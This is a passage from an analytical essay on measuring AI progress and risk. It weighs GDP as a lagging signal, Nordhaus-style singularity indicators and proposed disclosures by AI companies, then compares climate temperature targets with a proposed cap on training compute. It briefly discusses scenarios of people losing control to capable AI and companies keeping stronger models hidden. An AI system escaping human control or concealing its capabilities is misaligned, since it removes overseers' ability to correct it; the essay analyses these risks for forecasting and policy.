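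His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up strongly until around 1850. A ruler in Asia who waited for that growth before responding would have been more than a century late.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because growth was already unusual by 1700. By common estimates, Britain's population roughly doubled between 1000 and 1500, then more than doubled again by 1700. If the world's population had doubled every 500 years from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have grown about 4,000-fold, but rough estimates put the actual increase nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo replied that an observer could not have been sure of a change before 1700, and that the conquests had happened by then, but he conceded that the case supports him less than he had thought.

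### Would growth come first after all?

Christiano's main objection is that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies, so they could deploy each generation widely enough to raise growth in the months or years before a much better one arrives. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind.

A later version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, answers further objections, including that some extra growth should come before a disaster because AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not visibly accelerate until AI automates, say, 30% of the tasks people do, and that AI able to do that much could probably also do something that leads to a point of no return. The objection still holds if the dangerous skills are among the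 last that AI acquires.

Kokotajlo answers the objection that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure by saying he would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one. He would judge takeoff by whether small failures give warning before large ones, whether several different projects share the lead, and how alarmed people are. He imagines an AI as capable as a person that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It could outmanoeuvre its opponents but still be too expensive to change the economy much, so growth would rise only gently even after people had abruptly lost control. He agrees, though, that the market value of leading AI companies would be a considerably better proxy than world GDP.

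Matthew Barnett strengthened the argument in a comment on the original essay by citing research on steam engines, electric dynamos and computers. The research suggests that a major technology can reduce output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around it. Another reader objected that governments with nuclear weapons also try to make the future richer, and Kokotajlo clarified that by acceleration he meant world growth of about 9% a year or more.

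### Growth and productivity in 2026

American growth is still far below that. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the average since 1947 as 3.1%. A single strong quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows that growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025 but had fallen to 0.2% two quarters later. BEA also revised its estimate for the latest quarter up from 3.4%, a change about as large as an early effect of AI might be.

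Investment has changed much more. By the first estimate, spending on information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in that quarter, and spending on software rose at 9.6% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). The equipment boom adds little to GDP because so much of the hardware is imported. If an American company buys an imported server for $1 million, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and GDP, which subtracts imports, does not change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that the two effects are about equal in the revised figures.

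Productivity figures are harder to interpret. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). It rose by 2.4% over the whole year. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

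Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but the effect may be larger where AI use is concentrated. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster since generative AI appeared than it did before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

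So far, events support Kokotajlo's argument that GDP lags behind AI progress. AI capabilities have advanced enormously while total output has grown at a nearly normal rate, so anyone who inferred from GDP that little was happening would have been wrong. Events don't show that a point of no return comes before growth accelerates, because nobody has established that one has passed. Some economic statistics did reflect the change early, since investment in computing surged well before any acceleration in GDP.

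### Why official figures lag

The delay comes partly from the economy and partly from the statistics. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect official figures to show a transformation "only with long lags", because statisticians first have to update their classifications, surveys and even concepts. In 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about one user in 26 was paying. The national accounts do not record the other users' consumption as household spending.

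Statistics may also miss how production changes in firms that use AI to make something else. Coyle and Poquiz draw a comparison with the steam engine. If anyone had compiled tables of what industries bought from each other at the time, they would have shown more engines going into the cotton industry and more cotton coming out, but not the invention of the factory. Counts of factories and urban textile workers could have shown that. Present-day surveys similarly ask whether a firm has adopted AI but seldom how much it uses or for what. Coyle and Poquiz suggest watching electricity output in the meantime, since it is easy to measure and data centres need so much of it.

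### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Statistics other than total output could also show a transformation. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make growth faster and faster. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was "not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) kept three of the tests and added other measures to make twelve indicators, which the lab updates monthly.

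| Nordhaus's test | Why it matters | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can readily replace workers | If they can't, a shortage of workers limits growth however many machines there are | Not tracked, because regular estimates are difficult |
| Productivity growth rises | Better machines produce more for each hour people work | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Income goes to the owners of machines as they take over tasks | Strong evidence |
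| Capital grows faster than output | Machines become cheap and accumulate | Not tracked, because the ratio could eventually fall |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | They do a growing share of the work | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | New technology creates benefits that statisticians miss | Not tracked, because no regular estimates exist |

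Stanford rejected the fourth test because each machine might eventually produce more and more. Companies could build data centres long before those centres raised output, so the ratio of capital to output might rise before it fell.

One addition is the real interest rate, which could move early. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates. A rising return on machines would also push rates up. Stanford counts current rates as mild evidence, though government borrowing can raise them too. Another addition is the share of spending on electronics that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without human labour. The share is flat or falling slightly.

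The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation overall. Of the twelve indicators, two give strong evidence, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. For each indicator, the lab's researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, then simulate how the indicator might have fluctuated if it had stayed at its 2010 level. A recent value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% counts as mild.

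An indicator that has been rising since the 1990s can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are extending rises that began before generative AI. The same caution applies to labour's share of output, which BLS reports at 52.7%, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947. The indicators of output and productivity, which would show explosive growth directly, are all neutral. This is only partly reassuring, because by Trammell's argument output growth could stay flat even as technology improved and brought abundance.

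### How the AI economy can grow by 2,000% a year

Total output can also hide a small sector that is growing extremely fast. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a 2026 paper from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, estimates the American AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025, a little under 1% of GDP. The newsletter Import AI describes the paper's three ways of measuring growth.

The simplest measure is spending on computing, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, about 143% a year. The second, the amount of computing bought, grew faster, by more than 200% a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The third, quality-adjusted output, also counts improvements in the AI models, and it grew by about 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

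To make the adjustment, the economists hold performance on a benchmark constant and track the falling price of reaching it. They also make assumptions about how much cheaper training a model is becoming. Suppose answering a set of questions to a given standard cost $100 last year and costs $10 now. A firm that doubles its spending from $100 to $200 can get 20 times as many answers, so its quality-adjusted output has grown by 1,900%. In the 2025 estimate, output grew to nearly 24 times its previous level. Computing capacity slightly more than tripled, so more efficient AI accounts for a factor of up to eight.

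The result does not mean that AI did 24 times as much valuable work. Customers usually ask the most valuable questions first, so the millionth answer may be worth almost nothing. The figure also relies on benchmarks, which can greatly overstate what a model does in an office, as Naam found for METR's tasks. Revenue has grown much less than quality-adjusted output because the price of a given level of capability falls almost as fast as output rises.

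Statisticians also can't simply add 2,000% growth to GDP, because the result depends on which year's prices they use. If AI accounts for 1% of spending in both years, its quality-adjusted output grows by 2,600%, and nothing else in the economy changes, then total output rises by 26% at last year's prices. It rises by only about 1% at this year's prices, which make last year's AI almost free. American statisticians take a geometric average of the two, which would give 13%.

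The estimate is still useful as a warning. One of its economists, Anton Korinek, is affiliated with Anthropic, though he did most of the work before joining and outside his job there, according to the newsletter Import AI. The paper argues that computers and the internet mostly made workers more productive, whereas AI may replace them. If it does, a finance ministry that plans ten years ahead using conventional data could be unprepared for a collapse in revenue from wage taxes. The paper recommends that statistical agencies publish separate accounts for AI alongside GDP. One reader of the newsletter replied that GDP is a trailing indicator, meant to confirm whether a predicted transformation has happened rather than to warn of one. That is a fair defence of GDP, but it is also a reason to watch other measures for early warning.

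### Signals from AI models and the companies that build them

Tests of AI models give earlier signals because they can be run before customers adopt the models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It times people on a range of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. In METR's November 2026 report, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

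As a measure of speed, a 27-hour horizon would have shown a change that GDP did not, though it does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for 27 hours in an ordinary job.

Cotra, who now works at METR, wants evidence from inside AI companies as well. Mogensen and Stockton set out her proposals in *Beyond benchmarks*. Companies usually announce test scores when they release a product, so they could have a much stronger model that outsiders don't know about. Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading company sells products only slightly better than its rivals' while its secret models become far better. Cotra proposes that companies report their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

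Cotra also wants to know how much authority companies give AI. Executives often announce what fraction of their code AI writes, but people may still be checking all of it. She would count the code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A high number would mean that people had largely left the process, a possible sign that AI had begun to improve itself with little human help.

To measure productivity, Cotra favours randomised trials in which some developers can use AI on a task and others can't. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. A later trial suggested that AI sped programmers up, but its methods had problems. Companies could run larger trials whenever they introduce a new internal tool. She also likes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks between 100 and 200 specialists and skilled forecasters for detailed predictions, such as whether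 companies will report hiring more slowly because of AI. Over time, the results show whose view of the world leads to the most accurate predictions.

### Who should see the companies' numbers?

Companies may refuse to publish such figures because rivals could learn from them and incidents with misbehaving models are embarrassing. An outside body could instead collect the numbers and publish an industry average. Cotra doubts this would protect the companies, since there are so few leading ones that people could guess which was which.

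Another solution is to give the data to a government agency in confidence, much as a central bank can require banks to reveal their exposures. Such an agency could demand details that no company would publish. Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra sees the appeal but thinks open publication would be more useful. Nobody yet knows which indicators matter most, and many researchers need to debate the same data to find out. A small agency without enough technical staff might take too long to interpret the evidence, and the public might not believe its warning. She asks people to imagine governments trying to contain COVID-19 if they alone had seen the infection data.

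Her argument is strongest for summary figures, such as the best internal score each quarter or the share of code that no person reviewed. These would give rivals little help and let outsiders check an official warning. The argument is weaker for details of security failures, which attackers could exploit. Similarly, many central banks publish general assessments of the financial system but keep data on individual banks confidential.

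Even complete disclosure would mostly show how fast AI was advancing and how much work companies had given it. A company that reported that models wrote and reviewed nearly all its code might be close to curing several diseases, or it might no longer understand what its systems were doing. Economic growth is ambiguous in the same way. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, said in a May 2026 speech quoted by Import AI that a society which doubles both its GDP and its risk of extinction has done much worse than its national accounts suggest.

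## Why is global temperature a poor measure of success, and could AI have a target like 1.5 degrees?

Leigh objected that national accounts leave out danger. The best-known measure of a danger is the planet's average surface temperature, which governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to limit. Some people who worry about AI would like a similar limit for it. Temperature is a good summary of how much people have heated the planet but a poor guide to how well they live on it. AI doesn't have even a comparable measure of danger.

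### How scientists calculate it

Global temperature is an average over the hot tropics and the cold poles, so it does not describe conditions anywhere. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *The average temperature of the earth* points out that this average has no direct physical meaning but is still a very useful statistical indicator of climate change.

Scientists calculate global temperature from anomalies, which are differences between a place's temperature and its own average over a reference period. Suppose a mountain station normally averages 4 °C and a valley station 14 °C, and this year they record 5 °C and 15 °C, so both have an anomaly of 1 °C. If the mountain station then closes, the average of the raw readings rises from 10 °C to 15 °C, but the average anomaly is still 1 °C.

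The next step is to divide the globe into boxes, work out an anomaly for each and average them. NOAA's *Background Information* describes an American dataset with boxes of five degrees of latitude by five of longitude and a map for every month since January 1850. Boxes without stations are a problem, especially in the Arctic, which is warming faster than the rest of the world. Roz Pidcock of the website Carbon Brief describes how researchers filled the gaps in one leading dataset in 2013 and found twice as much warming over the previous 15 years as the original data had shown. A comparison by NASA shows that the main records now agree closely.

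The usual baseline is the average for 1850 to 1900, although a little warming probably happened earlier. One year is too short a period to describe a climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, averages over 20 years. But a 20-year average centred on this year would need ten years of data that do not exist yet, so scientists also estimate how much warming people have caused so far, using models to separate it from volcanoes, the sun and natural fluctuations. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, give the latest annual figures:

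| | °C above 1850–1900 |
|---|---|
| Observed, 2024 | 1.51 |
| Observed, 2025 | 1.39 |
| Caused by people, 2025 | 1.37 |
| Observed, average for 2016–2025 | 1.26 |
| Land only, average for 2016–2025 | 1.81 |
| Ocean only, average for 2016–2025 | 1.03 |

Human-caused warming is increasing by 0.27 °C per decade and would reach 1.5 °C around 2030. Individual years pass that level sooner. The UN's World Meteorological Organization puts January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the baseline in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports that October was 1.75 °C above the baseline, and that the EU's climate monitoring service considers it virtually certain that the whole year will exceed 1.5 °C, as 2024 did. Neither year is enough to establish whether the world has broken the Paris limit,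 because the agreement does not define how to measure warming and scientists use several methods.

### How 2 °C and then 1.5 °C became limits

Researchers began compiling large-scale temperature series in the 1870s to test theories of why climates change. They started using them to look for human influence only around 1980, as the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme explains in *When Temperature Became Global*, a synopsis of his forthcoming history with Sarah Dry. He considers global temperature as important as GDP and argues that it did not inevitably become so. In 1975, William Nordhaus, who later devised the tests for an economic singularity, was the first to combine the two numbers in one analysis.

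In 1992 governments promised at the Rio summit to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without specifying how much was dangerous. A German government advisory council proposed an upper limit of 2 °C in 1995. The European Union formally adopted it in 2005, and the UN climate conference in Cancun did in 2010. Small island states and the poorest countries had long pressed for 1.5 °C. The Paris Agreement committed countries to stay "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C.

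Science informed these numbers, but any limit also reflects a judgement about which harms are acceptable, because some harms are serious already and others become serious at 2 °C or 4 °C. Joeri Rogelj, who helped write a 2015 review of possible climate targets, told his employer, the research institute IIASA (2015), that a global climate target will always be political.

### Turning a limit into a budget

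The case for a temperature limit is that warming is the step between emissions and the harm they cause. *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (Rahmstorf, 2014) compares it with a limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases. Concentration is one step further from the harm, and the warming that a given concentration would cause was then uncertain by a factor of three. Governments might have had to renegotiate a concentration limit each time scientists revised their estimate. With a temperature limit, they can keep the goal and adjust only the emissions. Local conditions also follow the global average fairly well over periods of about 30 years, so one number can represent many risks.

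Another advantage of temperature, which few indicators share, is that a limit on it implies a budget for how much carbon dioxide people can still emit. This is because long-term warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total people have ever emitted, wherever and whenever they emitted it. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes.

Forster and colleagues do the calculation for 1.5 °C by starting from average human-caused warming in 2016–2025, which was 1.24 °C. They set aside another 0.10 °C for future warming from other causes, such as methane:

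1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

That is the budget from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of it by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar effects account for another 7 billion, which leaves about 140 billion. Forster and colleagues publish a figure of 130 billion, presumably because of rounding. People could emit that much from the start of 2026 and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. At the current 42 billion tonnes a year, it would last a little over three years.

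The budget is uncertain. It could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how far countries cut other pollutants, a range wider than the budget itself. The estimate has also fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since the IPCC's last assessment. Only about 250 billion of that is carbon dioxide emitted since then, and most of the rest comes from revised science. Even so, a government can compare a planned coal plant's emissions with the budget, which it could not do with a promise to avoid dangerous interference.

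### Where temperature goes wrong

The same proportionality makes temperature slow to respond to policy. Because warming depends on total emissions since the Industrial Revolution, one year's effort barely changes it. If the world halved its carbon dioxide emissions overnight, it would avoid about 21 billion tonnes in the first year and, at the IPCC's central estimate, less than 0.01 °C of warming. Natural fluctuations typically change the annual global temperature by about ten times as much. A government would therefore have to look at emissions to tell whether its climate policy was working.

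Those fluctuations have also misled people about the trend. The planet was cooler in 2025 than in 2024, even though people kept heating it. In 2026 a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, is pushing temperatures up. The head of the World Meteorological Organization stresses that El Niño releases heat already stored in the ocean and adds none to the planet (Trapnell, 2026, *El Niño to push 2026 among hottest years on record*). *A real-time Global Warming Index* (2017) proposed tracking only the human-caused part of warming, partly to make climate policy less volatile. A more direct measure is the planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs from the sun and what it sends back to space. Forster and colleagues estimate that the imbalance averaged 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 and 1.04 in 2006–2025. About 91% of the extra heat goes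 into the ocean.

Global temperature can even rise because of an improvement, such as cleaner air. Burning fuel releases particles called aerosols, many of which reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Human-caused warming has accelerated since the 2000s mainly because countries have cut this pollution. Aerosols also damage people's lungs, so the cuts have brought a large gain in health, but someone who tracked only temperature would see just the added warming.

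Global average temperature understates warming on land, where people live, because land has warmed by almost 0.8 °C more than the ocean. It also doesn't measure how exposed people are or how well they have prepared. Cyclone Aila devastated parts of Bangladesh in 2009. *Warm Planet, Cool Heads*, a review in The New Atlantis of a 2023 book by Hulme, attributes the devastation mainly to poorly maintained embankments and the rapid arrival of people in the most vulnerable coastal areas, along with dams on major rivers and the pumping of salty groundwater for irrigation. Many commentators had blamed climate change instead. Bangladesh could have saved lives by repairing the embankments, without changing the global temperature.

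Deliberately reflecting sunlight would show most clearly how temperature can fail as a measure of success. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, cooling the planet as aerosol pollution already does by accident. Hulme told Grist that this method, which is still hypothetical, is the only one that could control global temperature directly. Suppose governments used it to hold warming at 1.5 °C for thirty years while emissions continued at today's rate. They would meet the limit but add about 1,260 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough for nearly 0.6 °C of hidden warming that would soon appear if the spraying stopped. The oceans would also keep acidifying, because carbon dioxide acidifies them directly, regardless of warming. The lower temperature would still be worth having, since it would spare people some heatwaves. But the budget calculation would no longer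 connect the limit to emissions, and meeting the limit would no longer mean that people had stopped disrupting the climate.

### Would several vital signs be better?

In October 2014 the political scientist David Victor and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, argued in *Nature* that governments should drop the 2 °C goal. *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’*, an account from their university, UC San Diego, gives their reasons. They thought the goal was almost certainly unattainable, and that politicians could use it to pretend to be organising for action when most had done little, and as an excuse to neglect adaptation. They also objected that it did not specify what any country should do. Kennel said that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to."

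They also objected on scientific grounds that surface temperature had hardly risen since 1998, although the planet was still gaining heat, most of which went into the oceans. They compared the planet to a patient whose doctor checks blood pressure and heart rate as well as weight. Their "vital signs" included ocean heat content, greenhouse gas concentrations and Arctic temperatures. Victor told National Geographic (Nijhuis, 2014) that the 2 °C number "isn't very well connected to the damage".

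Rahmstorf replied the same day that 1998 was a misleading place to start, because an exceptional El Niño had pushed that year further above the trend than any other since 1880. He saw little harm in natural variation of about 0.1 °C, which might leave people unsure whether warming had reached 1.9 °C or 2.1 °C. Victor and Kennel had suggested an index of the risk from extreme events, which he thought would be far more erratic than global temperature. He also doubted their use of ocean heat as a guide to long-term danger, since the deep ocean will almost certainly release none of its heat for at least a thousand years. On feasibility, he cited the IPCC's estimate that staying within 2 °C would slow annual growth in consumption by 0.06 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.94%. He wrote that political pessimism might be justified, but that Victor and Kennel had presented it as if it were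 a physical or economic limit.

Other climate scientists accepted more of the criticism. *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes Thomas Stocker, then a co-chair of the IPCC, agreeing that the target is oversimplified. Nigel Arnell did not object to using vital signs to monitor the climate but thought that basing policy on all of them would be too complicated. Reto Knutti feared that governments would spend twenty years discussing which indicators to use. A year later, Knutti, Rogelj and two colleagues compared temperature with other possible targets, including gas concentrations and ocean heat, and concluded that temperature was the best single measure.

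Warming since 2014 has weakened the argument from the pause. The twelve years since then are set to be the twelve warmest on record. Victor and Kennel's pessimism looks more justified, at least for 1.5 °C. If human-caused warming continues at the present rate, it will pass 2 °C in the late 2040s, close to when Pierre Friedlingstein, another of the scientists Pidcock consulted, expected in 2014. Greenhouse gas emissions averaged a record 54.6 billion tonnes a year between 2015 and 2024, after governments had agreed on the limit. This supports the criticism that governments can adopt a temperature goal and still do too little, but nobody knows what emissions would have been without one, and there is some evidence that the growth of carbon dioxide emissions is slowing.

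Arnell's distinction between monitoring and policy seems the right way to settle much of the dispute. The doctor analogy fits monitoring, because a diagnosis takes many measurements. Forster and colleagues already track twelve sets of indicators each year, including sea level, rainfall and marine heatwaves, much as Victor and Kennel wanted. Negotiators still use one number. A policy target needs the agreement of 190 countries, which is harder to reach when there are more indicators to argue about.

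### Hulme's objection

Hulme's objection is more basic, because more and better climate indicators would not answer it. He accepts that people are warming the planet and that this is dangerous, but he rejects "climatism", the habit of explaining social and political troubles mainly by climate change and judging the future by it. In *The dangerous obsession with net-zero*, he describes how global temperature stands in for the welfare of people and nature, and how "net zero", the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit, then stands in for global temperature. Each substitution leaves something out, so a policy can achieve net zero and still fail people. Ogra (2024), in *We Need to Talk About Climatism*, shares his worry that the focus on temperature has shaped both the science and the politics.

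In one of Hulme's examples, hundreds of millions of poor people cook over wood, coal or dung, and the smoke contributes to millions of early deaths. Stoves that burn liquid petroleum gas would be much cleaner, but net-zero commitments have made international organisations reluctant to pay for them because the gas is a fossil fuel. Yet according to the New Atlantis review itself, switching would also reduce total greenhouse emissions. The problem here is the rule against petroleum, since a funder guided by temperature would have bought the stoves. A clearer conflict between limiting warming and improving lives would be a power station that gave a poor region its first reliable electricity but added to warming. Temperature reflects only the harm, so weighing it against the benefit requires information about people's lives.

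Hulme also thinks temperature limits mislead people about how the danger grows. He told Grist that there is no "cliff edge" at 1.5 °C or 2 °C and that the numbers are arbitrary. A clock in New York's Union Square counts down to July 2029 as the end of humanity's window for action. He expects repeated missed deadlines to make people cynical or lead them to give up. He would judge progress more by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover areas such as poverty, sanitation and schooling. People wouldn't take missing those goals in 2030 as a reason to stop trying.

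Hulme is right that nothing special happens at exactly 1.5 °C, but parts of the climate may have thresholds, even if nobody knows where. In 2014 Rahmstorf cited an IPCC assessment that the risk of irreversibly losing the Greenland ice sheet, and eventually raising the sea by seven metres, begins at about 1 °C of warming. If a loss is permanent, a government that misses the limit cannot catch up later, as it could with a delayed school-building programme. Indicators of present welfare would not detect this risk, because people could be getting healthier and better educated while the ice became unstable. Hulme's argument is strongest against using temperature to judge how people's lives are going, but it does not show that people can do without a measure of the danger.

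### A speed limit for AI

In March 2023, Cleo Nardo proposed an AI counterpart to the 1.5-degree target in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Nardo wanted humanity to limit growth in the computation used to train AI models to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050, which is 58% a year, or a hundredfold each decade. When Nardo wrote, the largest training runs were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, they would become 100,000 times larger in ten years. Under the limit, the same growth would take 25 years.

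The limit implies a ceiling for each year. Computation comes in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and Nardo took 10²⁴ of them as the ceiling for 2022. For any year Y, the largest permitted training run is:

10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) operations

For 2026, the limit comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-4, released two weeks before the proposal, used an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵, so under the limit it could not have been released until March 2029. Nardo deliberately set the starting point in the past, because if the limit depended on the date of an agreement, companies that wanted a looser limit would have a reason to delay the talks.

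Nardo copied the 2 °C target mainly to help people coordinate. The climate target gave governments, companies and campaigners a clear, measurable goal, a sense of urgency and a shared idea of success. Nardo attached no particular policy or justification to the AI limit, so that people who disagreed about both could still support it. Nardo did argue that faster growth would bring little benefit, because an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to something as disruptive as ChatGPT, and that people could meanwhile enjoy a long "summer harvest" from existing models.

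An AI target would be hard to enforce. The first countries to acquire nuclear weapons could threaten those that tried to follow, but having GPT-4 gave OpenAI no power to stop a rival from training a bigger model. However, nobody enforces the 2 °C target either, and Nardo meant the AI target as a first step towards coordination.

Measurement is a more awkward problem. AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a limit on raw operations would soon permit much more capable models. Nardo therefore proposed an adjustment. If a new method cuts the computation needed for a given score by a factor of ten, each operation that uses it counts as ten. The adjusted total may grow by only 58% a year, so if better methods cut the requirement to a third every year, a company at the limit would have to reduce its raw computation by almost half each year. The result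 would also depend heavily on who estimated the improvement, because a method might save a factor of ten on mathematics problems and a factor of two on translation, and there is no neutral way to average them. The adjusted limit is an estimate of capability rather than a count of physical operations, and capability, as Lewis argued, has no natural scale.

### What the comparison leaves out

Even a perfect count of computation would resemble carbon emissions more than temperature, because it measures an input. The climate limit is meaningful because scientists can link emissions to warming and warming to damage. A tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect on global temperature whether it comes from a hospital or a yacht, and scientists estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C. The link between warming and damage is less precise, but more warming reliably raises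 the risk of heatwaves and rising seas.

AI has no equivalent of the 0.45 figure. Nobody can calculate how much an extra 10²⁵ operations would add to the chance of a catastrophe, or even be sure that the chance would rise. The same amount of training could produce a system for designing medicines or one for breaking into computers, and even the second might be used to find weaknesses before criminals do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that training computation predicts risk only to a limited extent because it leaves out how people distribute and use a model. Different kinds of model also need very different amounts of computation. The report also notes that computation has advantages over most AI measures, since developers can estimate it before they train a model and outsiders may be able to verify it.

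Defenders of computation as a measure mostly accept that it is indirect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still argues for using it, because tests of finished models cannot cover every danger and a limit on computation lets governments act before a model exists. It would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. But a regularly revised limit would lack one of the main advantages Rahmstorf saw in the temperature limit, that the goal could stay the same while the science changed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which calls on a leading AI conference to help settle such questions, finds researchers divided between supporting computation thresholds, rejecting them and combining them with closer measures of risk. It describes a trade-off between computation, which is easy to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk, and data on how people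 use a model, which could capture risk better but are hard to collect.

Nardo could fairly reply that 2 °C was not a scientific threshold either, and that it was useful before anyone agreed it was the right number. But even a badly chosen temperature limit encourages less warming, which generally means less climate damage. A cap on training might delay a dangerous system, or it might delay a treatment for a disease while companies made existing models more dangerous by giving them more tools and authority. There is also less time to agree on a limit for AI. The 2 °C limit was adopted in Cancun fifteen years after the German council proposed it. If training runs kept growing at the rate Nardo described, they would become about 30 million times larger in the same period.

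A more modest use of computation is to choose which models to examine, which does not require a known link between computation and harm. A US executive order under President Biden, no longer in force, required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If such a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has wasted some effort on a report, but officials can still learn things from the tests that they could not learn from the amount of computation.

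## Can money measures be repaired to count what new technology gives people?

Limits on warming or computation address only the dangers of technology. Economists usually start with money when they judge what a technology gives people, because it puts a free chatbot and a safer car on the same scale. Several proposed repairs to GDP keep the money scale but replace market prices with other estimates of value, or adjust the total for inequality and the number of people alive.

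### What people would take to give something up

GDP-B adds consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, to official growth. To measure real growth, statisticians need last year's prices as well as this year's, but a product that did not exist last year had no price. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, start from the usual answer in economics, a reservation price just high enough that nobody would buy the product. They then treat the product's launch as a price cut from that level to the actual price, which for Facebook is zero. The benefit is the money a household would need to be as well off without the product. The economists add this as a separate term, so statistical offices do not have to recalculate their own figures.

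GDP can even move in the wrong direction when a free service replaces a paid one. As WhatsApp replaced paid text messages, telephone revenue fell and so did its contribution to GDP, while GDP left out the benefit of the new service. GDP-B includes that benefit. It also deals with the objection that people give up data and attention in exchange for free apps. Someone who hates the advertisements will accept less money to give up an app, so that amount already reflects those drawbacks.

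People may not answer honestly if nothing depends on what they say, so the group made some of its offers real. In a Dutch university laboratory, participants named the sum they would want for losing the use of their smartphone camera for a month. They knew that a lottery would pick one in fifty of them. If a selected participant's bid succeeded, the experimenters covered the camera with signed tape that would break if peeled off. From experiments like this, the economists estimate that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American welfare growth from 2004 to 2017. They estimate that improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points a year, enough to turn 2% growth into 2.6%. The smartphone figure is less certain because people who visit a Dutch laboratory are not representative of any country's population.

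### The value of a month with a chatbot

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They offered each person one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all such tools for a month. People only had to answer yes or no, which is easier than naming a price.

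The economists then fitted a curve to the answers:

share of users who accept p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p)

Λ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, and α and β are the values that best fit the data. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. To find the mean, the economists take the share who would refuse each amount and add these shares up from $0 to $500. They multiply the mean by the number of users and by twelve months, which for 2026 gives:

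$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
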